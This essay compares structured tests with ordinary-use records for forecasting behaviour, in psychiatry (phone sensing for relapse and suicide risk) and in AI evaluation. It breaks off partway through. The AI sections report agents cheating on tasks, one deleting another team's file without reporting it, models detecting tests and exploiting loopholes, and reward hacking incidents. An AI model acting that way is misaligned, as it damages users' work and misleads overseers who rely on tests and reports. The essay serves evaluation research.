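# Does Behaviour in Ordinary Use Predict How AI Systems Act Once Deployed Better than Structured Tests Do?

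## What is being compared, and what counts as predicting better?

Psychiatrists and AI developers both have to forecast behaviour that they mostly won't observe. A psychiatrist wants to know whether a patient will relapse in the coming months, and an AI company wants to know what a new model will do once millions of people use it. Both have relied largely on structured evaluations, which are tests where the tester fixes the tasks, setting and scoring in advance. Some researchers in each field now argue for using naturalistic records, which are data on behaviour in ordinary life or ordinary use, in situations no tester arranged. Whether these records forecast better depends a good deal on what one is trying to forecast.

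In psychiatry, a person with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder typically sees a clinician for a short appointment every few weeks. The clinician asks about sleep, mood and unusual experiences, may fill in a rating scale, and uses the answers to judge how the person is doing. For what happened between appointments, the clinician relies on the memory of the patient or a relative. The patient's phone, however, is there throughout and can collect data during that time. Passive sensing is the automatic collection of behavioural data by phones, wearables or home sensors, without any action by the person. Digital phenotyping is the broader term for using data from personal digital devices to measure someone's behaviour moment by moment in daily life.

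Around the time of a model's release, testers run it through a fixed set of scenarios and report a score. A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for instance by running commands and editing files) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file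 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The models differ enormously, but it is less clear what a buyer can conclude from this, because the 0.8% was measured for GPT-6.2 Astra in 25 situations that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in the company's own practice, where calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

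Writers on AI safety call the difference between test results and behaviour in real use the evaluation gap, and it may have become harder to close. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models more often distinguished test settings from real deployment and more often exploited loopholes in the tests. The report concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with similar decisions in real use and found this in all six of its models.

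### Setting, collection and timing

Arguments for naturalistic records tend to conflate three properties: whether the setting is natural or arranged, whether collection is passive or active (requiring someone to do something extra), and whether the record is continuous or a single snapshot. These are easy to mistake for a single contrast because phone sensing is natural, passive and continuous, while a clinic scale is arranged, active and a snapshot, but other methods combine the properties differently.

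| Method | Setting | Collection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic rating scale | Arranged | Active: the patient answers questions | Snapshot at each appointment |
| Ecological momentary assessment | Natural | Active: the person answers prompts | Several samples a day |
| Phone or home sensing | Natural | Passive | Close to continuous |
| AI benchmark | Arranged | Active: a tester supplies the tasks | Snapshot of one model version |
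| Production logs | Natural | Passive | Continuous while the model is in service |
| Deployment simulation | Mixed: real openings, new replies that no user receives | Active: the developer runs the model | Snapshot, usually before release |
| Users' incident reports | Natural | Active: a user writes a post | Irregular |

Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) consists of short questions that people answer several times a day in daily life, usually on a phone. The setting is as natural as it is for passive sensing, but the person has to cooperate. Caporusso, Melillo and colleagues (2025), in *Current limitations in technology-based cognitive assessment for severe mental illnesses*, describe a "moment selection bias" in which people skip prompts when they are tired, busy or somewhere awkward, and those may be the moments of interest. Passive sensing avoids this problem but has others, such as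 flat batteries, imprecise sensors and data that can be hard to interpret.

For AI systems, production traffic means the conversations and tasks a released model handles for real users, and production logs are the stored record of it. Deployment simulation is a hybrid, in which a developer gives an unreleased model the openings of real past conversations and grades its new replies. Incident reports also come from real use, but they cover only what people choose to report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents of agents misbehaving from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and each incident is included because somebody was annoyed or alarmed enough to write about it.

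The properties need to be separated because any of them could make a measure predict better. If phone data forecast relapse better than a monthly rating scale, the reason could be the natural setting, the absence of self-report, or the number of measurements. When a patient's state swings from day to day, the average of 30 independent daily readings has a random error about 5.5 times smaller (the square root of 30) than that of a single reading. Any measure that can be repeated 30 times would bring that gain, even an artificial one. A study that compares a month of sensing with a single interview therefore cannot show which property improved the forecast.

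The balance is different for AI models because a tester can rerun a benchmark as often as the budget allows. Gray Swan, by Faisal's account, repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs with a wide confidence interval, from 1.2% to 7.8%. More repeats would reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance within a scenario, but they wouldn't make the 25 scenarios more like the work a given customer gives the agent. A natural setting might help with that.

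### Ecological, predictive and incremental validity

Ecological validity is how well a measurement setting matches the setting where its results are applied. Caporusso and colleagues explain that standard cognitive tests have low ecological validity because patients take them in a controlled clinical setting and each test isolates one mental ability. Daily life mixes several abilities and adds distraction, multitasking and emotional pressure. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI similarly holds that the most useful evaluation of agents reflects the mix and length of tasks in real deployment, and describes building new tests from failures it observed in use.

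Predictive validity is how well a measurement forecasts a later outcome. Measurements that resemble real life may often have it, but the resemblance doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI found that when models improved on the tests it had built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in production. A phone's location data also come from real life, but they can mislead. A patient who hardly leaves home may look from those data like someone with avolition, the loss of motivation common in schizophrenia, though Caporusso and colleagues point out that a physical disability or a lack of money could produce the same data. An artificial test can also be useful for prediction. Cardiologists forecast heart trouble by having patients walk on a treadmill with electrodes on their chests, which resembles very little in a patient's day.

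Caporusso and colleagues also report that several studies found little or no relationship between passively sensed data and the measures researchers used to validate them. This gives some reason for caution about passive sensing, but many of the studies were small, and they tested agreement with existing measures at least as much as prediction. If the existing tests measure daily functioning badly, weak agreement could count against either the tests or the sensed data.

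The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" to mean how strongly a cue correlates with the thing it signals in an organism's usual surroundings, such as how well an object's height in the visual field indicates its distance. This is closer to what researchers now call predictive validity. Brunswik used "representative design" for matching the situations in an experiment to those in life. Psychiatrists and AI researchers today nearly always use "ecological validity" to mean a match between settings.

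Medical researchers often measure predictive validity with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a predictor ranks a random case above a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a relapse predictor has an AUC of 0.75, there is a 75% chance that it scores a random patient who relapsed higher than a random patient who did not.

A method can also be judged by its incremental validity, which is how much it improves a forecast beyond what measures that are easier to obtain already provide. Suppose a clinician can reach an AUC of 0.70 using only the number of earlier relapses in a patient's file. If phone data also reach 0.70 on their own, but the two together reach only 0.71, the phone data have added almost nothing. Similarly, a developer with a new AI model usually knows how the previous one behaved in production, and can forecast without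 any new measurement that the new one will behave about the same. Any method, whether it involves observing ordinary use or running structured tests, ought to beat that forecast.

### Base rates, capability and propensity

The base rate is how common an outcome is in a given population or body of traffic, and low base rates cause problems for every method. Suppose a grader, meaning a model or person that labels whether each response shows a given behaviour, wrongly flags 1% of conversations without that behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 real cases, and the grader also wrongly flags roughly 10,000 others.

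Base rates also separate a test score from a forecast. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Such a proportion treats every kind of harmful request as equally common, which real users' requests certainly are not. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

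calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They illustrate the formula with an old model, Claude 3 Haiku. On a benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts for hateful or toxic content, so it let through 2.2% and 4.9%, a difference of about two to one. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and requests for hateful content made up 0.14%. Multiplying the share let through by the prevalence gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content, a difference of about six to one. The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. If people in ordinary conversation phrase things more ambiguously than test writers do, the estimated share let through is wrong,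 and more accurate prevalence figures won't correct it.

Evaluations also differ in whether they measure capability, which is what a model can do when pushed, or propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. For example, an agent may be able to delete another team's files, but its propensity is how often it does so, such as in 4 of every 100 routine clean-ups. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) sorts most existing safety evaluations into these two categories. Anthropic classes safety evaluations as measures of propensity, and Gray Swan's cheating rate is also one. Bengio and colleagues' worry about undetected dangers concerns capability.

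Ordinary use is weak evidence about capability. Most users never push a model near its limits, so a log may be uneventful only because nobody tried. Finding out what a model can do takes somebody who tries hard, which is why Gray Swan also runs public competitions with prizes for people who break a model's safeguards. In the November 2026 round, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. The case for naturalistic records looks strongest for propensity, since what a model tends to do depends on the situations it encounters, and production traffic consists of those situations.

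### Five things one might want to predict

"Predicting deployed conduct better" can mean at least five different things:

1. how often a behaviour will occur in real use;
2. whether it will rise or fall when a new model replaces the old one;
3. which of several models is worse;
4. how bad the worst case will be;
5. how useful the model will be to the people who rely on it.

Which method predicts better may depend on what is being predicted. For example, three models might misbehave in 1, 2 and 4 of every 100,000 real conversations, but 10%, 20% and 40% of the time on a demanding test. The test ranks the models correctly and gets the ratios between them right. But if its results are used to forecast how often the models misbehave in real conversations, the multiplicative error (the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller) is 10,000×. A different method might put two similar models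 in the wrong order but land within 2× of every true rate, which would be far better for someone planning how many incidents to expect.

The Gray Swan figure of 0.8% is hard to use as a forecast of frequency, because outsiders don't know how often a customer's work offers the same openings for cheating. The test is more useful for predicting which of two models will cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and if the scenarios are even loosely related to real work, one would expect the newer model to cheat less there too. That expectation still needs to be checked against production data.

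A fixed test is better than logs for comparing models in one respect, because it gives every model the same tasks. Two companies' logs differ in their users as well as their models, so a higher rate of trouble in one may only mean that its customers ask for riskier things. Error bars still limit how precisely a test can rank models. A rate of 62.8% is clearly worse than 4.1%, but the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the best few models is uncertain. The ranking also depends on which behaviour is tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models, which were middling on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

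Both methods have trouble predicting the worst cases. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only for risks that researchers had already identified, and just 2 look for entirely unforeseen ones. Real use does reveal unforeseen problems. An automated classifier rated 121 of the reports in *Reward Hacking in the Wild* as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These reports are some evidence that such harm happens, but almost none of how often, because nobody counted the sessions that went fine. Perhaps for this reason, developers combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately look for bad behaviour, and states that each has shortcomings.

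Usefulness to the user may be the hardest target to predict, because so much of it lies outside the conversation. Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance, modelled on real Reddit posts. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person. The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for the generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support. Kempermann and colleagues had not formally validated the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction held for all three models and both subjects.

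The details that real users share about themselves may not fully solve this problem. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, and in one version they chose the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention. This did not fully close the gap. A grader reading production logs would presumably face much the same difficulty, because the user may never have mentioned the debts or the illness.

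## Why do some psychiatrists prefer passive sensing to clinic visits?

The main statements of the psychiatric argument date from 2016 to 2018, when most adults in rich countries already owned a smartphone. *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Kiang and colleagues, 2016) gave digital phenotyping its present definition and introduced Beiwe, a research app and data platform from Jukka-Pekka Onnela's laboratory at Harvard. *Digital Phenotyping* (Insel, 2017), a short article in JAMA, brought the idea to general medical readers.

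Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, argued that psychiatry had neglected behaviour while research concentrated for four decades on drugs, genes and the brain. By 2017 he worked for Mindstrong Health, a California company he had co-founded, which aimed to measure mood and cognition from the way people type and scroll on their phones. He disclosed his financial interest in the company. Mindstrong closed in 2023, and SonderMind, another mental health company, bought its technology.

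### The charges against the clinic

Insel first complains that visits are too short. Many clinicians have less than 15 minutes per patient, and few use any validated measure of mood or behaviour in that time. He cites a study of 14 practitioners who relied on clinical judgment alone. They noticed the deterioration in 15 of the 70 patients (21.4%) whose symptoms had worsened.

That is a poor result, but it supports measurement in general more than it supports phones. A questionnaire in the waiting room might have identified many of the other 55. Insel argues that measurement should be passive because clinicians have no time for rating forms, and patients who often skip their medication may well skip self-ratings too.

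Visits are also rare. If appointments are 28 days apart and a bad spell lasts five days, the chance that an appointment falls within it is about 18%. Torous, Onnela and Keshavan (2017), in *New dimensions and new tools to realize the potential of RDoC*, note that infrequent assessments often miss brief symptoms. Missing them can have serious consequences in schizophrenia. Torous, Kiang and colleagues cite research in which up to 40% of patients who left hospital on antipsychotic medication relapsed within a year. The warning signs can appear abruptly and far from any clinic, so clinicians often learn of them only after the patient has become psychotic.

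Clinic visits are also limited by their reliance on patients' memories. On Beiwe's *Science* page, Onnela's group argues that people tend to reconstruct their past instead of recalling it. Many psychiatric illnesses also impair cognition, which makes self-report even less reliable. Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021) add in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* that some patients lose insight into their symptoms as a relapse approaches. If so, self-report may be least reliable shortly before a relapse, when clinicians most need it.

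The last objection to clinic visits is that patients behave differently in a consulting room, because it is an unusual place and they know that someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. Torous, Kiang and colleagues expect less of it when patients carry their own phones, and they designed Beiwe to give very little feedback so that the measurement would disturb behaviour as little as possible.

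Blood pressure offers a medical precedent. Hsin, Fromer and colleagues (2018), in *Transforming Psychiatry into Data-Driven Medicine with Digital Measurement Tools*, point out that systolic pressure recorded over 24 hours of ordinary life is more strongly associated with mortality than systolic pressure taken in a clinic. (Most of these authors worked at Verily, a health technology company owned by Google's parent, so they too had a stake in the argument.)

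But people in phone studies also know that someone is recording them. They have signed consent forms, and Insel describes them as "essentially collaborators". It seems plausible that people forget about an app after a few weeks but not about a psychiatrist across the desk, though neither Insel nor Torous and colleagues report measuring this.

In a 2018 talk, also titled *Digital Phenotyping*, Insel argued that current measurement in psychiatry was subjective, episodic, clinic-based and burdensome, and that the field needed measurement that was objective, continuous, ecological and passive. Of these four qualities, objectivity is the doubtful one for phone sensing, because it takes a good deal of inference to get from a sensor reading to a claim about someone's mental state.

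### From sensor readings to a prediction

While a phone is moving, the Beiwe app can record its GPS position about once a second, usually to within 30 to 50 feet. The accelerometer, which measures movement, takes 5 to 100 readings a second. The app also logs when the screen turns on and off. On Android phones it records the time, direction and length of calls and texts, though not their content. Together these raw data come to about a million observations per person per day.

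Mindstrong focused on typing. Insel's slides describe 45 keyboard and scrolling patterns, such as the delay between pressing the space bar and typing the next character. The company applied 23 mathematical transformations to each pattern, producing 1,035 candidate measures. In 27 volunteers, the resulting measures correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with scores on standard cognitive tests.

With so many candidate measures and so few people, some strong correlations will appear by chance. If none of the 1,035 measures were really related to a given test score, about 52 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Mindstrong planned to guard against this with cross-validation (fitting on one part of the data and checking on another) and replication studies.

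The second step turns raw data into features, which are daily or hourly summaries that might mean something clinically. Henson and colleagues calculated 15 features from GPS data alone, including time at home, distance travelled, the regularity of a person's daily movements and location entropy. Location entropy measures how evenly someone's time is spread over different places. The standard formula is

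H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Suppose a man spends 12 hours of a day at home, 6 at work and 6 at a friend's flat. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so

H = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits

A month later he spends 21 hours at home and 3 at the friend's flat. The shares are now 0.875 and 0.125, and the entropy drops to about 0.54 bits. It would be zero if he stayed at home all day.

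A fall in entropy is as ambiguous as other location data, and the formula doesn't account for which places he visits. If he spent 12 hours at a bus station, 6 at home and 6 wandering around a park, the entropy would still be 1.5 bits, although any clinician would want to know where he had been.

Sleep features take even more inference. A phone can't measure sleep directly, so researchers estimate it from periods when the phone is still, the screen is off and, in some systems, the room is dark and quiet. They measure sleep regularity by how much the estimated bedtimes and waking times vary from day to day. Henson and colleagues warn that a phone left on a table for several hours can look like sleep or inactivity.

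Next, a statistical model is trained to link the features to an outcome, which in psychiatry a clinician normally supplies. In the relapse studies, the outcome comes from hospital records, interviews and rating scales. Any errors in those sources carry over into the model, even though its inputs come from daily life.

### Comparing people, and comparing a person with their own past

Researchers use these models in two ways. The first is to compare people with one another, for instance to see whether those with low location entropy are more depressed. Insel cites a study of 48 people in which the variability of several phone measures correlated with mood ratings. Hsin and colleagues describe another study, in which features of heart rate distinguished 23 people with post-traumatic stress disorder from 25 without it, with an AUC of 0.86. Such comparisons could help with screening or diagnosis.

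In studies of relapse, researchers have mostly compared each patient with their own past behaviour. For example, Anna might usually spend 20 hours a day at home, and Ben 10, with a standard deviation of 2. If Ben's figure rises to 18 and Anna's doesn't change, Anna still looks more withdrawn than Ben, but he is now four standard deviations above his own baseline.

Psychiatrists have a clinical reason to prefer this approach. In interviews, patients with schizophrenia describe early warning signs of relapse that differ greatly from person to person but tend to recur in the same person. Researchers call this pattern a relapse signature. One patient may stop answering calls and another may start phoning people at 3 a.m., so averaging their call activity would hide both changes.

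However, the baseline takes time to establish. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Ricci, Sarni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limits the method for patients who are newly ill or have just changed clinics. Clinicians are likely to know least about these patients.

### Relapse in schizophrenia

*Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed test of a purely passive system. It uses data from CrossCheck, a trial that gave Android phones to patients from a New York psychiatric hospital for a year. The analysis covered 60 patients with schizophrenia or related disorders, 18 of whom relapsed. Of 20,137 days of data, 726 (3.6%) fell within the 30 days before a relapse.

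Adler and colleagues trained a neural network called an autoencoder on days well away from any relapse. The network compresses each hour's data into fewer numbers, then uses them to estimate the original data. It learns to do this fairly well for ordinary hours, so a large error suggests unusual behaviour. The system marked a day as an anomaly if the day's average error exceeded a threshold set for that patient.

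Anomalies were 108% more common in the 30 days before a relapse. In the median patient, the system flagged 25% of days in that period and 12% of other days. A clinician following such a patient would therefore see three or four flagged days in an ordinary month and seven or eight in the month before a relapse, but could not tell from a single alert whether a relapse was coming.

The results also varied widely between patients. Specificity, the share of ordinary days that the system correctly left unflagged, ranged from 0.14 to 0.96 across the middle half of patients, so for some patients the system flagged nearly every day.

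A more serious problem is that Adler and colleagues tuned each patient's threshold on some of that patient's pre-relapse days and tested it on other such days. Fourteen of the 18 patients relapsed only once, so their tuning and test days came from the same month. A clinic trying to predict a patient's next relapse would have no such days to tune on, so I expect performance would be lower.

The sensor data also sometimes contradicted the clinical notes. One patient's estimated sleep increased before each relapse, but according to the notes on one of those relapses, he was barely sleeping. Another patient seemed to have more conversations, although a clinician had found that she had mostly stopped speaking. Adler and colleagues suggest that the sleep estimate may have included hours when the patient was just lying still, and that the microphone may have picked up other people's voices.

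Missing data may have hidden some warning signs. Among the patients who relapsed, the median patient's phone recorded nothing for about a quarter of all hours. Adler and colleagues filled these gaps with average values, which made the missing hours look ordinary. A patient who switched off the phone out of paranoia could therefore have looked healthier in the data than one who left it on.

Henson and colleagues report better figures from 63 patients and 27 healthy volunteers in Boston. Their system flagged people who had unusual readings in two areas on the same day, such as mobility and sleep. It caught 89% of those who relapsed and correctly cleared 75% of those who did not. But it also used surveys and a cognitive game, so it wasn't purely passive, and none of the relapses led to hospitalization. Participants stayed in the study for 3 to 12 months, and those who stayed longer had more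 time both to relapse and to have an unusual day.

Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, tested a similar mix of sensors and surveys in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. Of 76 patients, 20 relapsed. Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times, very close to Adler and colleagues' figure, but only 13 of the 188 anomalies (6.9%) were true positives. Both results can be right because relapses have a low base rate.

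These studies make it fairly likely that a phone can detect changes in behaviour before many relapses, but they give much less reason to think that a clinician could act on the alerts. The 2024 review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* shows that several of the papers analyse the same CrossCheck data, so the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Ricci and colleagues, who searched the literature up to March 2026, concluded that no biomarker of any kind was yet accurate enough for routine decisions about maintenance treatment.

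### Sensors in the home

A phone records its owner's behaviour only if the owner charges and carries it, which can be hard for someone with dementia. Home sensors avoid this problem. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* (Rama, Zuberi et al., 2025) reviewed 26 studies of passive sensing, many of which used home sensors. Infrared sensors detect someone entering a room, and contact sensors register a door opening. A pressure-sensitive film under the mattress can pick up breathing and the tiny movements that a heartbeat causes. Other devices send out weak radio signals and use the reflections to estimate walking speed and sleep.

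One study of older adults with heart failure linked episodes of worsening to less activity, a faster heart rate and disturbed sleep. In another study, older people with home monitoring had fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions, though the savings in healthcare costs were not statistically significant. Other studies found that people with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes dementia, used the kitchen and bathroom more often, had more interrupted sleep and missed more medication than healthy people.

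Only two of the 26 studies involved people with dementia. In one, the system alerted family carers when a relative's activity departed from its usual pattern. In the other, residents reportedly functioned more independently with monitoring, and one came to need less help at night. These results are useful for care but are weak evidence about forecasting. A difference in kitchen visits between two groups doesn't show that the sensors could predict which individual will decline. In a shared home, a simple motion sensor also can't identify who walked into the kitchen.

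### The assumption behind the case

Hsin and colleagues state the central assumption that continuous measurements will provide useful signals beyond the sporadic ones from clinic visits. Phone data might be useful simply because they cover the days between appointments. They might also predict a patient's future better than a clinician could with a rating scale and the patient's history.

Early studies typically checked whether phone features correlated with standard clinical ratings. A strong correlation would suggest that a phone can stand in for the rating scale on days without an appointment. It wouldn't support the less plausible claim that the phone also adds useful information to the score the clinician already has on the day of an appointment.

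Insel conceded in 2017 that it was "not clear" whether continuous smartphone measures would predict clinical outcomes better than occasional rating scales in a clinic. Even if they did, he thought, they would still have to improve patients' care, which no study had yet tested.

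## Does passive sensing predict better than clinical measures and questionnaires?

Since Insel's concession in 2017, researchers have compared sensors with questionnaires several times, most often as predictors of suicidal thoughts. This is a fair test of the sensors because suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, so continuous recording should have a large advantage over occasional appointments.

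*A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* (Büscher, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) found eleven studies that tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour from phones or wearables. The most common signals were phone use, sleep and physical activity, and the samples ranged from 25 to 2,881 people. Only four studies tested whether adding passive data improved a forecast based on what people reported about themselves, and in three of them it did not.

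The exception was a study of 25 suicidal inpatients who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal. Adding this signal to patients' own reports of their mood improved seven of eight models of how severe their suicidal thoughts were, but worsened seven of eight models of whether they had such thoughts. With only 25 patients, both results are weak evidence.

Büscher and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to judge passive sensing. They rated nine of the eleven studies as having a high risk of bias in how the outcome was measured, often because the researchers relied on a single questionnaire item. Only three studies tested their models on data not used to build them.

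### Sensors against daily questions

The clearest comparison of those three comes from *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing* (Czyz, King and colleagues, 2023), which followed 102 people aged 18 to 25 who had recently gone to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. For eight weeks, they answered four short surveys a day on subjects such as hopelessness, agitation and closeness to other people, and wore a Fitbit wristband that recorded heart rate, steps and sleep. They reported suicidal thoughts on about a third of the days.

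Czyz and colleagues used each day's data to predict whether a participant would have suicidal thoughts the next day. They cross-validated the model on five groups of participants, keeping all of a participant's days in the same group. Otherwise, a model can score well on new days just by recognising the person.

The model using daily questions reached an AUC of 0.84, the one using wristband data reached 0.56, and the one using both reached 0.84. At the threshold Czyz and colleagues used, the wristband model caught 59% of the days with suicidal thoughts and correctly classified 50% of the days without them, while random guessing would get about 50% of each right.

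Czyz and colleagues also checked whether the surveys did better only because they asked directly about suicidal thoughts, since current thoughts are a good guide to later ones. When they repeated the analysis without those questions, the AUC fell to 0.76, still far above the wristband's.

Some of the surveys' accuracy probably came from identifying which people tended to have suicidal thoughts, not just when they had them. The survey model used each person's running average as well as their latest answers, and the AUC compared days from different people. But the wristband model also used running averages, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two.

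Part of the explanation may be that some of the wristband's signals hardly changed from day to day. Only about 10% of the variation in resting heart rate was within the same person, compared with more than half of the variation in the frequency of suicidal thoughts. Steps and sleep varied a lot from day to day, but the procedure for choosing predictors dropped the step counts, and the final models didn't include sleep either. Czyz and colleagues note that location or communication data, which they didn't collect, might have predicted better.

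Participants also wore the wristband for only 56% of the available minutes, although it is supposed to need no effort. They answered 64% of the surveys, and could earn up to $304 depending on how many they completed, so an ordinary clinic might get fewer answers.

Two much larger studies followed medical interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, when rates of depression rise sharply. Büscher and colleagues describe the first, which covered 2,881 interns who started between 2018 and 2020. A model using demographic and clinical information from before the internship predicted suicidal thoughts three months later with an AUC of 0.735. Adding Fitbit data on sleep, activity and heart rate raised this to 0.739. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra predictor and is lower for better models, rose from 1125.0 to 1155.2, so the tiny gain in AUC didn't justify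 the additional variables.

Horwitz, Kentopp and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning with intensive longitudinal data to predict depression*, studied 2,459 interns from the following year. Each evening, an app asked them to rate their mood that day from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated each person's average mood, how much it varied, and the share of days without an answer. They calculated the same three statistics for ten Fitbit measures, then predicted depression and suicidal thoughts at the end of the first 92 days.

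| Study and outcome | AUC without sensors | AUC with sensors alone | AUC with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czyz and colleagues: suicidal thoughts the next day | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| The same, without survey questions about suicidal thoughts | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Interns of 2018–2020: suicidal thoughts at three months | 0.735 | not reported | 0.739 |
| Interns of 2020–2021: suicidal thoughts at three months | 0.736 | not tested | 0.699 |
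| Interns of 2020–2021: depression at three months | 0.749 | not tested | 0.750 |

Adding Fitbit data made forecasts of suicidal thoughts worse in the second group of interns. Only 6.8% of them, or about 167 people, reported such thoughts at the end of the period. The Fitbit added 30 variables to the three from the mood diary, and with so few cases a model can easily fit coincidences in the training data. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that the Fitbit variables mostly added noise. More complex models, which can pick up interactions between variables, did worse than simple ones.

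The mood diary, by contrast, needed only 14 days of answers to a single daily question to predict depression at the end of the quarter with an AUC above 0.70. It needed about seven weeks to predict suicidal thoughts to the same standard.

These results are fairly strong evidence that wristband data add little to self-report for predicting suicidal thoughts. The studies didn't test every sensor, and all three used self-report to measure the outcome, which probably gave the questions an advantage. Sensors might do better at predicting what people do.

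### Suicide attempts and emergency visits

The best passive-sensing result in the review does concern behaviour. *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring* (Barrigon, Romero-Medrano and colleagues, 2023) followed 225 psychiatric outpatients in Madrid with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Over six months, 18 of them attempted suicide and 14 went to an emergency department for psychiatric care. Data from the patients' own phones predicted these 32 events up to a week ahead with an AUC of 0.78.

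The app divided each day into 48 half-hour slots and recorded distance travelled, steps, whether the patient was at home and whether they used any app. A statistical model then sorted each patient's days into at most ten types, such as active days and quiet ones. A second model estimated the probability that the mix had changed abruptly, for example from five active and two quiet days a week to two active and five quiet. The system raised an alert when the probability of such a change during the previous seven days passed a set threshold.

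The system looked for changes in routine and didn't learn from past suicide attempts, so it is less likely to have been fitted too closely to the 32 events. But Barrigon and colleagues didn't test it on a separate group of patients, and at least one of them is affiliated with eB2, the organisation behind the app.

A system with an AUC of 0.78 would also produce many false alarms, because the events were rare. The app monitored patients for about 140 days on average, or some 31,400 patient-days in total. If the seven days before each event count as risk days, there were at most 224 risk days, or 0.7% of the total. An AUC of 0.78 allows a threshold that catches about 70% of risk days and clears about 70% of the others. At that threshold, the system would flag 157 risk days and around 9,350 ordinary days.

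Barrigon and colleagues had no questionnaire or clinician's rating to compare with the phones, but they cite two studies of other methods. In one, a model that combined clinicians' assessments, patients' reports and health records predicted suicide attempts after an emergency visit, with AUCs of 0.76 over one month and 0.77 over six. In the other, a pilot study, answers to repeated questions about suicidal thoughts during a hospital stay predicted attempts in the month after discharge with an AUC of 0.89. These numbers shouldn't be used to rank the methods, because the AUC depends on the mix of patients. Separating high-risk from low-risk patients is easier in a varied group than in one where everybody has a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, as in Madrid. Still, the figures suggest that other methods might match the phones' AUC of 0.78.

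A little more evidence suggests that sensors predict actions better than they predict thoughts. A scoping review from August 2026, *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, covers a study in which patients who spent more time at home than usual had about twice the odds of a suicidal event the following week. The study found no link between any location measure and suicidal thoughts the following week. But time at home predicted events only weakly (AUC 0.64).

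### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

Location data should predict depression better than it predicts suicidal thoughts, because people with depression often lose interest in going out. Several small studies found this pattern. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it held in a much larger and more varied group.

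Müller and colleagues used the same app, MindDoc, to collect data from 57 students at one campus and from 5,262 users across the United States. Participants answered questions about mood and symptoms up to three times a day, and after two weeks the app produced a depression score. The researchers used GPS data to separate people with at least mild symptoms from people with none. Among the students, the AUC was 0.82. Students with symptoms changed location less often and had lower location entropy.

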